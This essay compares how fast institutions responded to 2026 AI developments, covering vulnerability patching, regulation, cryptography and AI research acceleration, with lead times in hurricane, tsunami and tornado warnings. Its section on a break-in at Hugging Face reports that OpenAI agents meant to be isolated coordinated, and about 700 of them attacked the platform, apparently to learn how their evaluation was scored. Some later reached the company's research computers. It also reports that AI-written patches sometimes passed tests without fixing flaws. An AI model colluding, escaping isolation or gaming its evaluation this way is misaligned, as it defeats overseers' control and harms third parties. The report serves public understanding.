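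Formal measures took about eight weeks. On June 1 the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land. The next day President Trump signed an executive order that tells agencies to set up a voluntary process in which developers give the government early access to their models for up to 30 days, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but disliked parts of it. The postponement delayed the order by only twelve days, but the signed version was less demanding.

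Lawyers writing on Mondaq describe the order as a response to concerns about Mythos and an OpenAI model. Those concerns were likely at least part of the reason for it, but A&O Shearman also mentions months of debate inside the administration, so the order was not solely a reaction to one announcement.

The most concrete government step came on June 10 from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of US civilian agencies' networks. CISA ordered those agencies to deal with the most dangerous flaws within three days, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. Agencies rank each flaw by whether the affected system is on the public internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. An agency that cannot fix a system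 in time may switch it off or disconnect it, according to iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*. CISA cited AI-assisted attackers in general as a reason for the order, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026), so Mythos may have been only one of several causes.

Unlike the executive order, the directive requires fixes by a set date. But it binds only federal civilian agencies, so it doesn't cover most hospitals, water utilities and banks.

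### Finding flaws and fixing them

The slowest part of the response to Mythos was repairing the software. Much of the world's software is open source, meaning anyone may read and reuse its code, and its maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic's models search this code for flaws, and the company or one of six outside security firms reports what the models find. The table gives Anthropic's (2026) figures for November 2.

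| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The stages are not strict subsets of one another, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers, without an outside check. Almost seven months after the announcement, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. A flaw counts as patched once a maintainer releases a fix, but many users may not have installed it. The share of flaws that meets the definition of protection used for the response lag is therefore lower still, and nobody has measured it.

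VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, finds that a smaller share has been fixed. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only the 217 flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without being marked fixed, so about 4% of the flaws reported to maintainers were marked fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains that Anthropic's count of 629 is higher because it includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report.

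The larger number is the better guide to how many flaws maintainers have repaired, and it gives a different trend. VulnCheck stresses that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November. But in September its researcher Patrick Garrity quoted Anthropic's wider count as 421 in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). By that measure, fixing had not stalled, because maintainers patched 208 more flaws in about two months.

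Patching was falling further behind, though. The ledger grew from 2,298 reported flaws in September to 5,083 in November, even after Anthropic removed many duplicates, a correction that its *About this dashboard* (2026) describes. At least 2,785 of the November reports were therefore new, or thirteen for every new patch. Maintainers had had many of the reports for only a few weeks, so 12% is too low an estimate of the share they will eventually fix.

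Anthropic wrote in the May 22 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, report and patch flaws. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched, so the typical wait is longer.

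Some of the reports also overstated the problems they described, wasting time that maintainers could have spent on flaws that matter. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. He rejected 19 as not being security flaws and rated six as low severity. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so his results are weak evidence about ordinary software. But Garrity found a similar tendency across the ledger. Among the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

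In October Anthropic opened a free scanning service for projects that ask for it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws because it lacked reviewers. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything at once. Sending reports unchecked removes a queue at Anthropic but leaves the checking to the maintainers, who were already the slowest part of the process.

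Organisations that fix their own code move much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using a generally available Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes this largely to their owning the code. Most repairs by Glasswing's partners never appear in the public ledger, as KIberblick notes, so the open-source figures make the programme look less effective than it has been. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations on June 2.

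AI could in principle also write the missing patches. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two mid-2026 models to repair six complex flaws under varied instructions. The models rarely blocked every route of attack while preserving the program's behavior, and some patches passed the tests without fixing the underlying flaw. Newer models may do better, and six difficult flaws do not represent all repairs, but the result suggests why maintainers cannot accept AI-written patches without reading them.

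So far attackers have made little visible use of these flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. In August Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the total number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year, even though the number recorded was rising sharply. This is good evidence that the worst fears of April had not come true, but weaker evidence about the thousands of flaws still unpatched, because most are not in the public catalogue and an attack on one could go unnoticed.

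Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Some of the credits paid for repairs, but the 25-to-1 ratio is hard to defend now that finding flaws is easier than fixing them. It shows how hard it was in April, even for Anthropic, to foresee that the delay would be in repairs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

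In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Unlike with Mythos, the harm came before most of the response. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed to be isolated had been in contact with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

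The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, and the researchers published on August 26, 44 days after that period ended. OpenAI had already revealed some of the main facts in a talk at the security conference Black Hat, one of the investigators recalls on the blog Planned Obsolescence. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry into the causes of such behaviour could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Publishing the basic facts first and the causes later makes sense, because other developers need to know quickly that their agents might cooperate in this way, and they can start checking before anyone has explained why.

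OpenAI had not contained the wider problem when the period under investigation ended. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that on July 19 five agents used other agents' work to gain access to the company's research computers.

On September 29, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) in *What's In A Name?* On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Because the auditors are due a month before the standards, they may spend their first weeks working out what to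 audit.

The order of these events does not prove that the break-in caused the Accord. Policymakers in Washington had been arguing about frontier models since at least the spring, and the June order already included a request for developers' voluntary cooperation. If the Accord would have come anyway, the 78 days between July 13 and its signing do not measure how quickly institutions responded to the break-in.

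California's lawsuit of November 16, filed 126 days after July 13, is more clearly connected to the attack. The state accuses OpenAI of inadequate safeguards and calls the attack a foreseeable result, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026). Filing the suit did not itself protect anyone, but a court may eventually order changes or make carelessness more expensive.

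### Three days in cryptography

The quickest official assessment concerned a mathematical result. Lattice cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, protects data with problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found. The Record (2026) reports in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

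The attack would let a quantum computer solve certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than exponentially. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main US standards for lattice-based cryptography. The panel expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant cryptography. On December 3 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues the standards, announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in both ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

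Much of the work was done before November 30. NIST had published both standards in August 2024, after a public competition that began in 2016, so reviewers had exact specifications to compare with the attack. Everyone also knew which agency had to respond. The proofs were written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, so the experts could spend their time on what the results meant for systems in use. The panel's assessment is dated November, which suggests that its members saw the papers before the public did. If so, the three days don't cover the whole review.

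NIST also had nothing to implement, because it left its standards unchanged. If the panel had found ML-KEM broken, NIST could have announced that just as quickly, but banks, browsers and governments would have needed years to replace it. The same competition had produced a signature standard that does not rely on lattices, which would have shortened the search for a substitute, but organizations would still have had to install it. The case is evidence that a prepared field can judge a new result in days, but how quickly the field could protect itself against a bad one remains untested.

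### Seven months to recognise faster research

At Anthropic, the slow step was judging what capability gains meant. In April, staff saw that Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend, but attributed them to causes other than AI-accelerated research. They concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, but wrote in the *System Card* that they held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

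Anthropic published another risk report in August. On November 5, METR criticised that report for understating the acceleration and published its own assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold.

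From the April doubts to that filing, 217 days passed. Not all of this delay was necessarily avoidable, because Anthropic may have been right in April. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the early warning threshold. If they had, the delay was 118 days. Either delay is long for a hazard whose main evidence was inside the company from the start. Staff had to interpret their own measurements, rather than wait for a patient to reach a clinic or a laboratory to identify a virus. Concluding that a model had crossed the threshold had consequences for their employer.

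METR's access evidently helped, but there is no proof that its estimate prompted the filing. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable worry about this particular evidence, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR and the company.

The filing reported a finding about risk but did not itself add a safeguard. On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. Its chief executive said that no incident had prompted the delay, and counting it as a response to the threshold would be a guess.

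### European duties that moved further away

The European Union's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the first of these duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026. On July 27, six days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect. It delayed the first duties by sixteen months, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by twelve months, to August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

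In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards that companies were to follow were not ready. Lawmakers had originally allowed two years, which was not enough time to prepare them. There is a reasonable case for the delay, since companies that must prove their software is accurate and well supervised may produce only paperwork if there is no agreed way to measure either. But job applicants and patients still face the risks in the meantime.

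The same amendment contained a much faster measure, a ban on apps that use AI to create fake nude images of people. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026 (Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*), 128 days after the amendment took effect. A ban on one recognisable product needs no new technical standard, whereas the high-risk duties cover many industries and require each to show that it has managed its risks.

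### Where the time went

The table shows the seven moments for all five cases. "Unclear" means the date is uncertain, and brackets mark unproven links.

| Moment | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Break-in at Hugging Face | Lattice cryptography | Faster research at Anthropic | EU high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Unclear, by April 7 | Unclear | Unclear | Disputed; perhaps by July 15 | No single crossing |
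| Detectable | By February 24, perhaps earlier | Unclear, by July 13 | Unclear | Disputed; first doubts by April 7 | Before the Act was proposed in April 2021 |
| Detected | Before April 7 | Unclear | Before November 30 | November 5, by METR | By April 2021 |
| Notified | Some partners weeks before April 7 | Unclear | By November 30 | Unclear | Does not apply |
| Decided | April 7 at the latest | September 29 (link to break-in unproven) | December 3 | November 10 | 2024; revised July 2026 |
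| Protection in place | Access restricted by April 7; 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched by November 2 | Auditors due December 31, standards January 31, 2027 (link unproven) | No change to standards; switch to them continues | Unclear | Due December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028 |
| Harm possible | Unclear; two flaws exploited by November 9 | By July 13 | Unclear; needs a quantum computer | Unclear | Already |

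The slowest stage differed from case to case. For Mythos, it was the repairs, which were far from finished 209 days after the announcement, although everything up to the announcement had taken at most 42 days. For AI research, it was recognising the hazard, and in Europe it was the work between passing a law and applying it. The slowest stage is harder to identify for the break-in because many dates are missing, but the 124 days between the Accord and the deadline for standards are longer than the 78 days before the Accord. Notification was quick where its timing is known, as it usually was in outbreaks.

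The public could learn little about the speed of protection from the speed of a statement. Bank chiefs heard about Mythos on the day of the announcement, yet months later maintainers were receiving thirteen new reports for each patch. NIST answered in three days because it had nothing to replace. In both cases, the speaker controlled the statement, but protection would have required work by many other people.

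Protection was fast where one organisation could apply it alone. Anthropic could restrict its own model at once, OpenAI could tighten its controls on Astra, and CISA could set federal agencies a three-day deadline because it had authority over them. Such protection also tends to be temporary. On June 9, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Other developers were also catching up, including those whose models anyone can download. The restriction gave defenders a head start of about two months, but the repairs in open-source software needed far longer.

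## Lead time in hurricane and tsunami warning

Disaster planners have the same problem as the maintainers of open-source software, but in hours or minutes rather than months. To see whether a warning leaves people enough time, they subtract the time that protection takes from the lead time:

Margin = lead time − time needed for protection

A county that has 30 hours of lead time and needs 36 hours to evacuate is six hours short, but a family with 12 minutes' warning of a tornado and a basement two minutes away has ten minutes to spare.

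### The latest moment to order an evacuation

Hurricane planners call the time needed to evacuate an area the clearance time. The National Hurricane Center's *Making Informed Decisions* (2024), a training course for local officials, measures it from when the first evacuating vehicle enters the road network to when the last one reaches safety, including time spent in traffic jams. Craig Fugate, a former head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2023) that it starts when officials decide to evacuate. Fugate's definition is safer for planning because hours can pass between the decision and the first car entering the road.

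The last car has to be off the road well before landfall, since driving becomes unsafe once winds reach 39 miles per hour, the threshold for a tropical storm. FEMA's *Evacuation Decision Assistance Tool for Government Officials* (2007) therefore subtracts the clearance time from the arrival of those winds:

Latest order = arrival of 39 mph winds − clearance time

Horry County in South Carolina, which includes the resort of Myrtle Beach, has a clearance time of 27 hours if hotels are busy and residents respond at a medium pace. If forecasters expect 39 mph winds at 8 p.m. on Thursday, the county has to order the evacuation by 5 p.m. on Wednesday. An order at that hour would put many drivers on the road at night, and the State of Rhode Island's *How Evacuation Decisions Are Made* advises officials to allow for daylight and for the time the news media need to reach people. A careful county might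 therefore give the order at 8 a.m. on Wednesday, 36 hours before the winds are expected. If it waits until 8 a.m. on Thursday, it is 15 hours too late, and the last cars will not be safe until 11 a.m. on Friday.

Horry County's clearance time ranges from 18 to 31 hours, depending on the assumptions. Going from a slow public response to an immediate one changes it by only four hours, while going from low to extreme hotel occupancy changes it by nine. Road bottlenecks limit how fast people can leave, so having fewer cars helps more than having everyone leave at once, which is a good reason to ask tourists to go home early.

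FEMA's *HURREVAC* (2024) describes a free program that combines the latest wind forecasts with local clearance times to suggest when to start an evacuation, so officials no longer do this calculation by hand.

### Watches and warnings

Northern Virginia Community College's *Hurricane Basics* explains that a hurricane watch means hurricane conditions are possible in an area within 48 hours, and a hurricane warning means forecasters expect them within 36 hours. In practice, the National Hurricane Center counts back from the expected arrival of tropical-storm winds, as evacuation planners do. It also issues watches and warnings for storm surge, the rise in sea level that a storm drives ashore, with the same lead times. A tornado watch typically covers several hours, and a tornado warning less than one.

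Horry County's clearance time is 27 hours, so officials have 21 hours to decide after a watch is issued and nine after a warning. In Lee County, on Florida's southwest coast, a regional study put the clearance time for the most exposed zone at 36 hours, which leaves no time to decide after a warning. Officials there have to decide during the watch, when forecasters still describe the danger as only possible.

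### Forecast error grows with lead time

Ordering an evacuation earlier means relying on a less accurate forecast. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports the distance between where the National Hurricane Center predicted each Atlantic storm's centre would be and where it went. The last column gives the radius that the agency uses in 2026 to draw its forecast "cone", which it sets so that two thirds of recent errors fall inside. Distances are in nautical miles, each about 1.15 ordinary miles.

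| Hours ahead | Average error, 2025 | Average error, 2020–2024 | Cone radius, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 33 | 34 | 39 |
| 36 | 43 | 46 | 49 |
| 48 | 53 | 59 | 62 |
| 72 | 85 | 90 | 95 |
| 96 | 111 | 129 | 134 |
| 120 | 162 | 185 | 200 |

A simplified case shows how this affects an evacuation. A storm is heading straight for a straight coast, and its surge will flood a stretch of 40 nautical miles whose exact location is unknown. To cover every landfall point inside the cone, officials must evacuate the cone's full width plus 20 nautical miles on each side. With 36 hours of lead time, that is 138 nautical miles of coast, of which the surge will flood 29%. At 72 hours it is 230 nautical miles, of which 17% will flood, and at 120 hours it is 440, of which 9% will flood. About one storm in three would still go outside the cone.

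People who evacuate unnecessarily lose money and time, and some come to harm on the road. Daniel Noah, a National Weather Service meteorologist, estimates that 20% of the six million people who evacuated for Hurricane Irma in 2017 did not need to, according to WUSF's *Did Lee County's 'Just-in-Time' evacuation protocol for Hurricane Ian cost lives?* (2022). An official who orders an evacuation three days ahead will usually move many people who did not need to leave, even if the decision was right.

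Errors in forecasting a hurricane's track one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades, so officials can act earlier without causing more unnecessary evacuations. Forecasts of a storm's strength have improved less. In 2025, errors in predicted wind speed were above their five-year average at every lead time, and 40 to 50% above it at lead times of 60 hours or more, largely because so many storms strengthened rapidly. A county with an accurate track forecast can therefore still badly misjudge the storm surge.

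### What Google DeepMind's model adds

AI has recently improved track forecasts. Google DeepMind's weather model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP story carried by eNCA. The company tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024, and Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) puts the gain at roughly a decade of normal progress.

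A model that gains a day over earlier models gains less than a day over the official forecasts that counties receive, because the National Hurricane Center's specialists already blend many models. Cangialosi and colleagues report 2025 results for the DeepMind model and the official forecasts on the same Atlantic storms. At 72 hours, the model's average error was 66.5 nautical miles and the official forecast's was 81.4. The official forecasts had an average error of about 66.5 miles at 63 hours, so the model added roughly nine hours of lead time. It added about 12 hours at the 48-hour mark, but at 120 hours it was slightly less accurate than the specialists. In the eastern Pacific, the gain reached about 20 hours for four-day forecasts. These figures come from a single season, with only 103 Atlantic forecasts at 72 hours, so they could shift considerably.

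Nine hours is still a lot to a county that has only nine hours to act after a warning. But better accuracy increases lead time only if officials act sooner. They can instead give the order at the usual time and evacuate less of the coast, and officials who were criticised for moving too many people last time may well prefer that.

DeepMind's model looks better in single storms than it does on average. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias approached in October 2026, conventional models first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs. A county that followed one model, even one that is good on average, might evacuate the wrong town and then have to reverse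 its decision. The center added DeepMind's model to some of its blended forecasts in 2026, so part of the gain should now reach counties through the official forecast.

### Lee County before Hurricane Ian

Hurricane Ian came ashore in Lee County at about 3:05 p.m. on Wednesday, September 28, 2022. Under the county's emergency plan, a 10% chance of six feet of storm surge indicated that the most vulnerable areas needed to evacuate. By 11 p.m. on Sunday the National Hurricane Center was forecasting four to seven feet for the county's entire coast, according to *Florida's Lee County ordered first evacuations more than a day after forecasts* (Miller, Hilk and Devine, 2022). Five counties to the north issued evacuation orders on Monday. The Japan Times (2022) reports that Lee County decided to see how the forecast developed overnight. The county ordered its first evacuations at about 7 a.m. on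 Tuesday.

That was 32 hours before landfall, for a zone with a clearance time of 36 hours. But people did not have 32 hours. At 6:30 p.m. on Tuesday the county sent a text telling them to find shelter, or stay where they were, by 8 p.m. If 8 p.m. is taken as the deadline, the arithmetic is as follows:

| | Hours |
|---|---|
| From the forecast that met the plan's criterion to the deadline | 45 |
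| Clearance time | 36 |
| Time left for deciding | 9 |
| Time the county took to decide | 32 |
| Shortfall | 23 |

The county could have slept on the decision and still met the deadline, provided it gave the order by 8 a.m. on Monday.

Officials blamed the forecast. The county's log for that period, which Fox 4 obtained for *The Evacuation Investigation*, shows that they were holding off partly because the storm's path was unclear and they had little surge data. The forecast was uncertain. Ian was moving roughly parallel to the coast, so a small change of heading could shift the landfall a long way. According to WUSF's (2023) summary, the federal review found larger forecast errors than usual, and the predicted peak surge rose from seven feet to twelve only a day before landfall. Nobody in the county could have known on Monday how bad the flooding would be, but the plan did not require them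 to know. It set a low threshold to allow for uncertain forecasts, and the forecast had met that threshold on Sunday night.

The county manager, Roger Desjarlais, also misread the cone. He told reporters on Monday that the centre of the cone was the best place to be three or four days out, because the storm would never follow that path. He was right that a storm seldom hits the exact point predicted, but it is even less likely to hit any other single point, so a county in the middle of the cone has more reason to act than its neighbours.

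Some of the delay came from county policy. In 2010 the county had replaced a "just in case" approach, which planned for a hurricane one category stronger than forecast, with a "just in time" approach meant to avoid moving too many people. Wayne Daltry, a former regional planning director, told WUSF that the older approach would have cleared the islands three days ahead, the river and bay fronts two days ahead and the interior on the last day. Staging the order this way eases the trade-off because the people who leave on the least accurate forecast are the relatively few in the most danger.

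In The Christian Science Monitor's *Evacuation orders, safety, and Florida’s hurricane culture*, John Renne, who directs an urban studies centre at Florida Atlantic University, said the county's decision seemed reasonable because Ian might have continued towards Tampa and extra cars could have clogged the highways. Other defenders of the county pointed to residents who stayed despite the order. On the morning of landfall, the county's shelters held 4,000 people and had room for 40,000. About 35,000 people used them before Irma, when the county gave its order two days ahead. Irma was a larger storm and its order covered a much larger area, so the comparison doesn't prove that timing made the difference.

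Storm surge killed 41 people in Florida during Ian, 36 of them in Lee County, according to federal figures in Florida Realtors (2023). Nobody has established how many of them would have left if the county had ordered an evacuation on Monday. The county can still be faulted for the delay, because it had written down in advance what forecast would justify an evacuation, received that forecast in time, and then waited for a better one before giving the order.

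### Distant and nearby tsunamis

Tsunami forecasters are uncertain about different things. Within minutes of an earthquake they can calculate when a wave will arrive, because its speed depends almost entirely on the depth of the water:

Speed ≈ √(9.8 × depth in metres), in metres per second

In an ocean 4,000 metres deep, a tsunami travels at about 200 metres per second, or just over 700 kilometres per hour. A coast on the far side of an ocean therefore has many hours before the wave arrives, while a coast beside the fault may have less than half an hour. The height of the wave is much harder to predict, since it depends on how far the sea floor moved and over what area.

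On December 26, 2004, a magnitude 9.1 earthquake off Sumatra caused the Indian Ocean tsunami, which reached the Indonesian city of Banda Aceh within about 20 minutes, Sri Lanka and India in roughly two hours, and Somalia in about seven. Some 230,000 people died, most of them in Indonesia but tens of thousands on coasts where there was time to walk inland. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii issued its first bulletin 15 minutes after the earthquake. It greatly underestimated the magnitude and addressed the bulletin to Pacific countries, since the Indian Ocean had no warning system and the center had no established contacts there. Sri Lanka would have had well over an hour to respond if anyone had passed on a warning. Governments have since built a warning system for the Indian Ocean, which fixes this problem for Sri Lanka but can do much less for Banda Aceh, where the waves arrive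 so soon.

Japan had one of the world's best-prepared tsunami warning services when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off its northeast coast at 2:46 p.m. on March 11, 2011. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first tsunami warning three minutes later, predicting waves of six metres for Miyagi prefecture and three for Iwate and Fukushima. The waves were over ten metres in many places, and about 18,500 people died or went missing.

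The agency had used a quick method that underestimates very large earthquakes. Its first estimate was magnitude 7.9, which corresponds to about a forty-fifth of the energy actually released. It raised the predicted heights at 3:14 p.m. and again at about 3:30, after offshore buoys registered a large wave. By then many towns had lost power, people had missed the updates, and the sea was already reaching parts of the coast. Early reports of a first wave only 20 centimetres high probably reassured others. Someone living behind a ten-metre sea wall who heard "three metres" could reasonably conclude they didn't need to leave. The agency was still right to warn people quickly, but it gave an exact height before it knew how large the earthquake was, and that made the warning misleading.

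In March 2013 the agency changed its warnings. When an earthquake may exceed magnitude 8 and its size is still unclear, forecasters now assume the largest earthquake considered possible in that area. The first warning describes the expected wave as "huge" or "high" instead of giving a height, and figures follow once better measurements arrive, typically after about 15 minutes. The agency also no longer publishes the heights of small early waves while it expects much larger ones. Japan has since installed a network of 150 seabed stations off its Pacific coast that can measure a tsunami before it reaches land.

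On July 30, 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula tested warning services across the Pacific. The Japan Meteorological Agency again underestimated the earthquake, first issuing an advisory for waves of up to one metre and upgrading it about an hour later to a warning of up to three metres. In 2011 a correction that slow would have come too late for much of the coast, but this time the earthquake was far enough away that the upgrade came before the waves. Authorities advised around two million people in Japan to evacuate, and Hawaii had about six hours to clear its shoreline, but the waves measured in both places were under two metres. One woman in Japan died when her car went off a cliff as she was evacuating.

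Much larger waves hit the coast near the fault and flooded the port of Severo-Kurilsk. A tsunami in 1952 had killed more than 2,000 people in and around the town, and survivors rebuilt it on higher ground. In 2025 its residents went uphill, and Russian authorities reported no deaths from the tsunami.

### Why people near the source must leave on their own

On a coast near the fault, waiting for even an excellent warning may use up too much of the time available to escape. Suppose the wave will arrive 25 minutes after the shaking starts and high ground is a 15-minute walk away. Someone who leaves as soon as the shaking stops, after three minutes, has seven minutes to spare. Someone who waits five minutes for an official warning and then spends ten finding relatives and asking neighbours will be five minutes too late. Such delays are normal. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning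 Systems* (2018) finds that people almost always pause between receiving an alert and acting on it. A faster warning could save at most five minutes, so this person would reach high ground just as the wave arrived. Treating the earthquake itself as the warning saves all five minutes and can also remove much of the ten-minute delay.

In the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the first waves reached parts of the Indonesian island of Simeulue less than ten minutes after the earthquake. The island had no sirens, but islanders had passed down the story of a tsunami in 1907, with the instruction to run for the hills after a strong earthquake. Seven of about 78,000 people died.

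Practice had a similar effect at schools in Kamaishi, Iwate, in 2011. Pupils at two schools near the sea ran uphill soon after the shaking, then moved higher when the first places they reached looked unsafe. Nearly all of the city's roughly 3,000 schoolchildren survived. Okawa Elementary School in Miyagi had no settled place to evacuate to. Teachers there kept pupils in the playground for most of the 51 minutes between the earthquake and the wave, although they had more than enough time to climb the hill behind the school. Seventy-four children and ten teachers died.

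People can also learn from drills to go to the wrong place. In the same part of Kamaishi, residents had held tsunami drills at a community disaster centre because it was close, although it was not an official tsunami refuge. Many people went there in 2011, and more than a hundred died when the water filled it. Rehearsal makes people act quickly without asking questions, so officials have to choose the right destination beforehand.

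### When more lead time stops helping

Sutter and Simmons (2010), in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*, directly tested whether longer tornado warnings save more lives. They analysed almost 21,000 American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, comparing casualties at different lead times with those from tornadoes that struck without warning. They adjusted for factors such as the tornado's strength, the time of day and the local population.

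| Lead time | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1–5 minutes | −19% |
| 6–10 minutes | −51% |
| 11–15 minutes | −31% |
| 16–20 minutes | +57% |
| 21–30 minutes | +49% |
| Over 30 minutes | +11% |

Injuries fell at every lead time, by between 23% and 44%, but with no clear further gain after 15 minutes.

Sutter and Simmons suspect that the increase in deaths with long warnings is an anomaly, and it does not show that long warnings kill people. Only 347 of the tornadoes killed anyone, and 41 caused half of all deaths, so a few disasters can account for most of the deaths in a row of the table. The most violent tornadoes also tend to come in large outbreaks, when forecasters are alert and warn early. Some people whom the records count as warned never heard the warning. In 1987 a tornado killed 30 people in Saragosa, Texas, 22 minutes after forecasters issued a warning, but many residents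 watched Spanish-language television networks that did not broadcast it.

The levelling-off is more believable because it has a simple explanation. Getting to an interior room takes a minute or two, and nearly everyone who is going to hear a warning has heard it within 10 or 15 minutes. After that, people have no further use for extra time. Better warnings would therefore have helped most for tornadoes with little or no lead time. Between 2000 and 2004, 46% of tornadoes had a lead time of five minutes or less, and Sutter and Simmons estimate that ideal warnings for those alone would have cut total deaths by a further 21%. Forecasters could not achieve this simply by warning sooner, because with the same technology they would also issue more false alarms.

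The 15-minute limit applies to people with a safe place nearby. Mobile homes made up under 8% of American housing but accounted for 43% of tornado deaths, and the National Weather Service advises their residents to leave. Someone who has to wake two children and drive to a public shelter may need well over 15 minutes, and an average across all households could hide how much a longer warning helps them. A shelter inside the mobile home park could help these residents as much as a longer warning, because they could reach it sooner.

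## How much lead time frontier AI gives

Lead time on a dangerous AI capability has to come from trends in what models can do, tests that developers run before release, the months before open-weight models catch up, or delays that developers impose on themselves. Nobody can watch the capability itself approach, as forecasters can with a hurricane. Each of the four sources can give weeks or months, but any of them can turn out shorter than planners expect.

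### Forecasting from trends

The most widely used trend comes from METR, which gives models tasks that skilled people have also done. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

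A steady doubling time converts any delay into a difference in ability:

Growth during a delay = 2^(delay in months ÷ 3.6)

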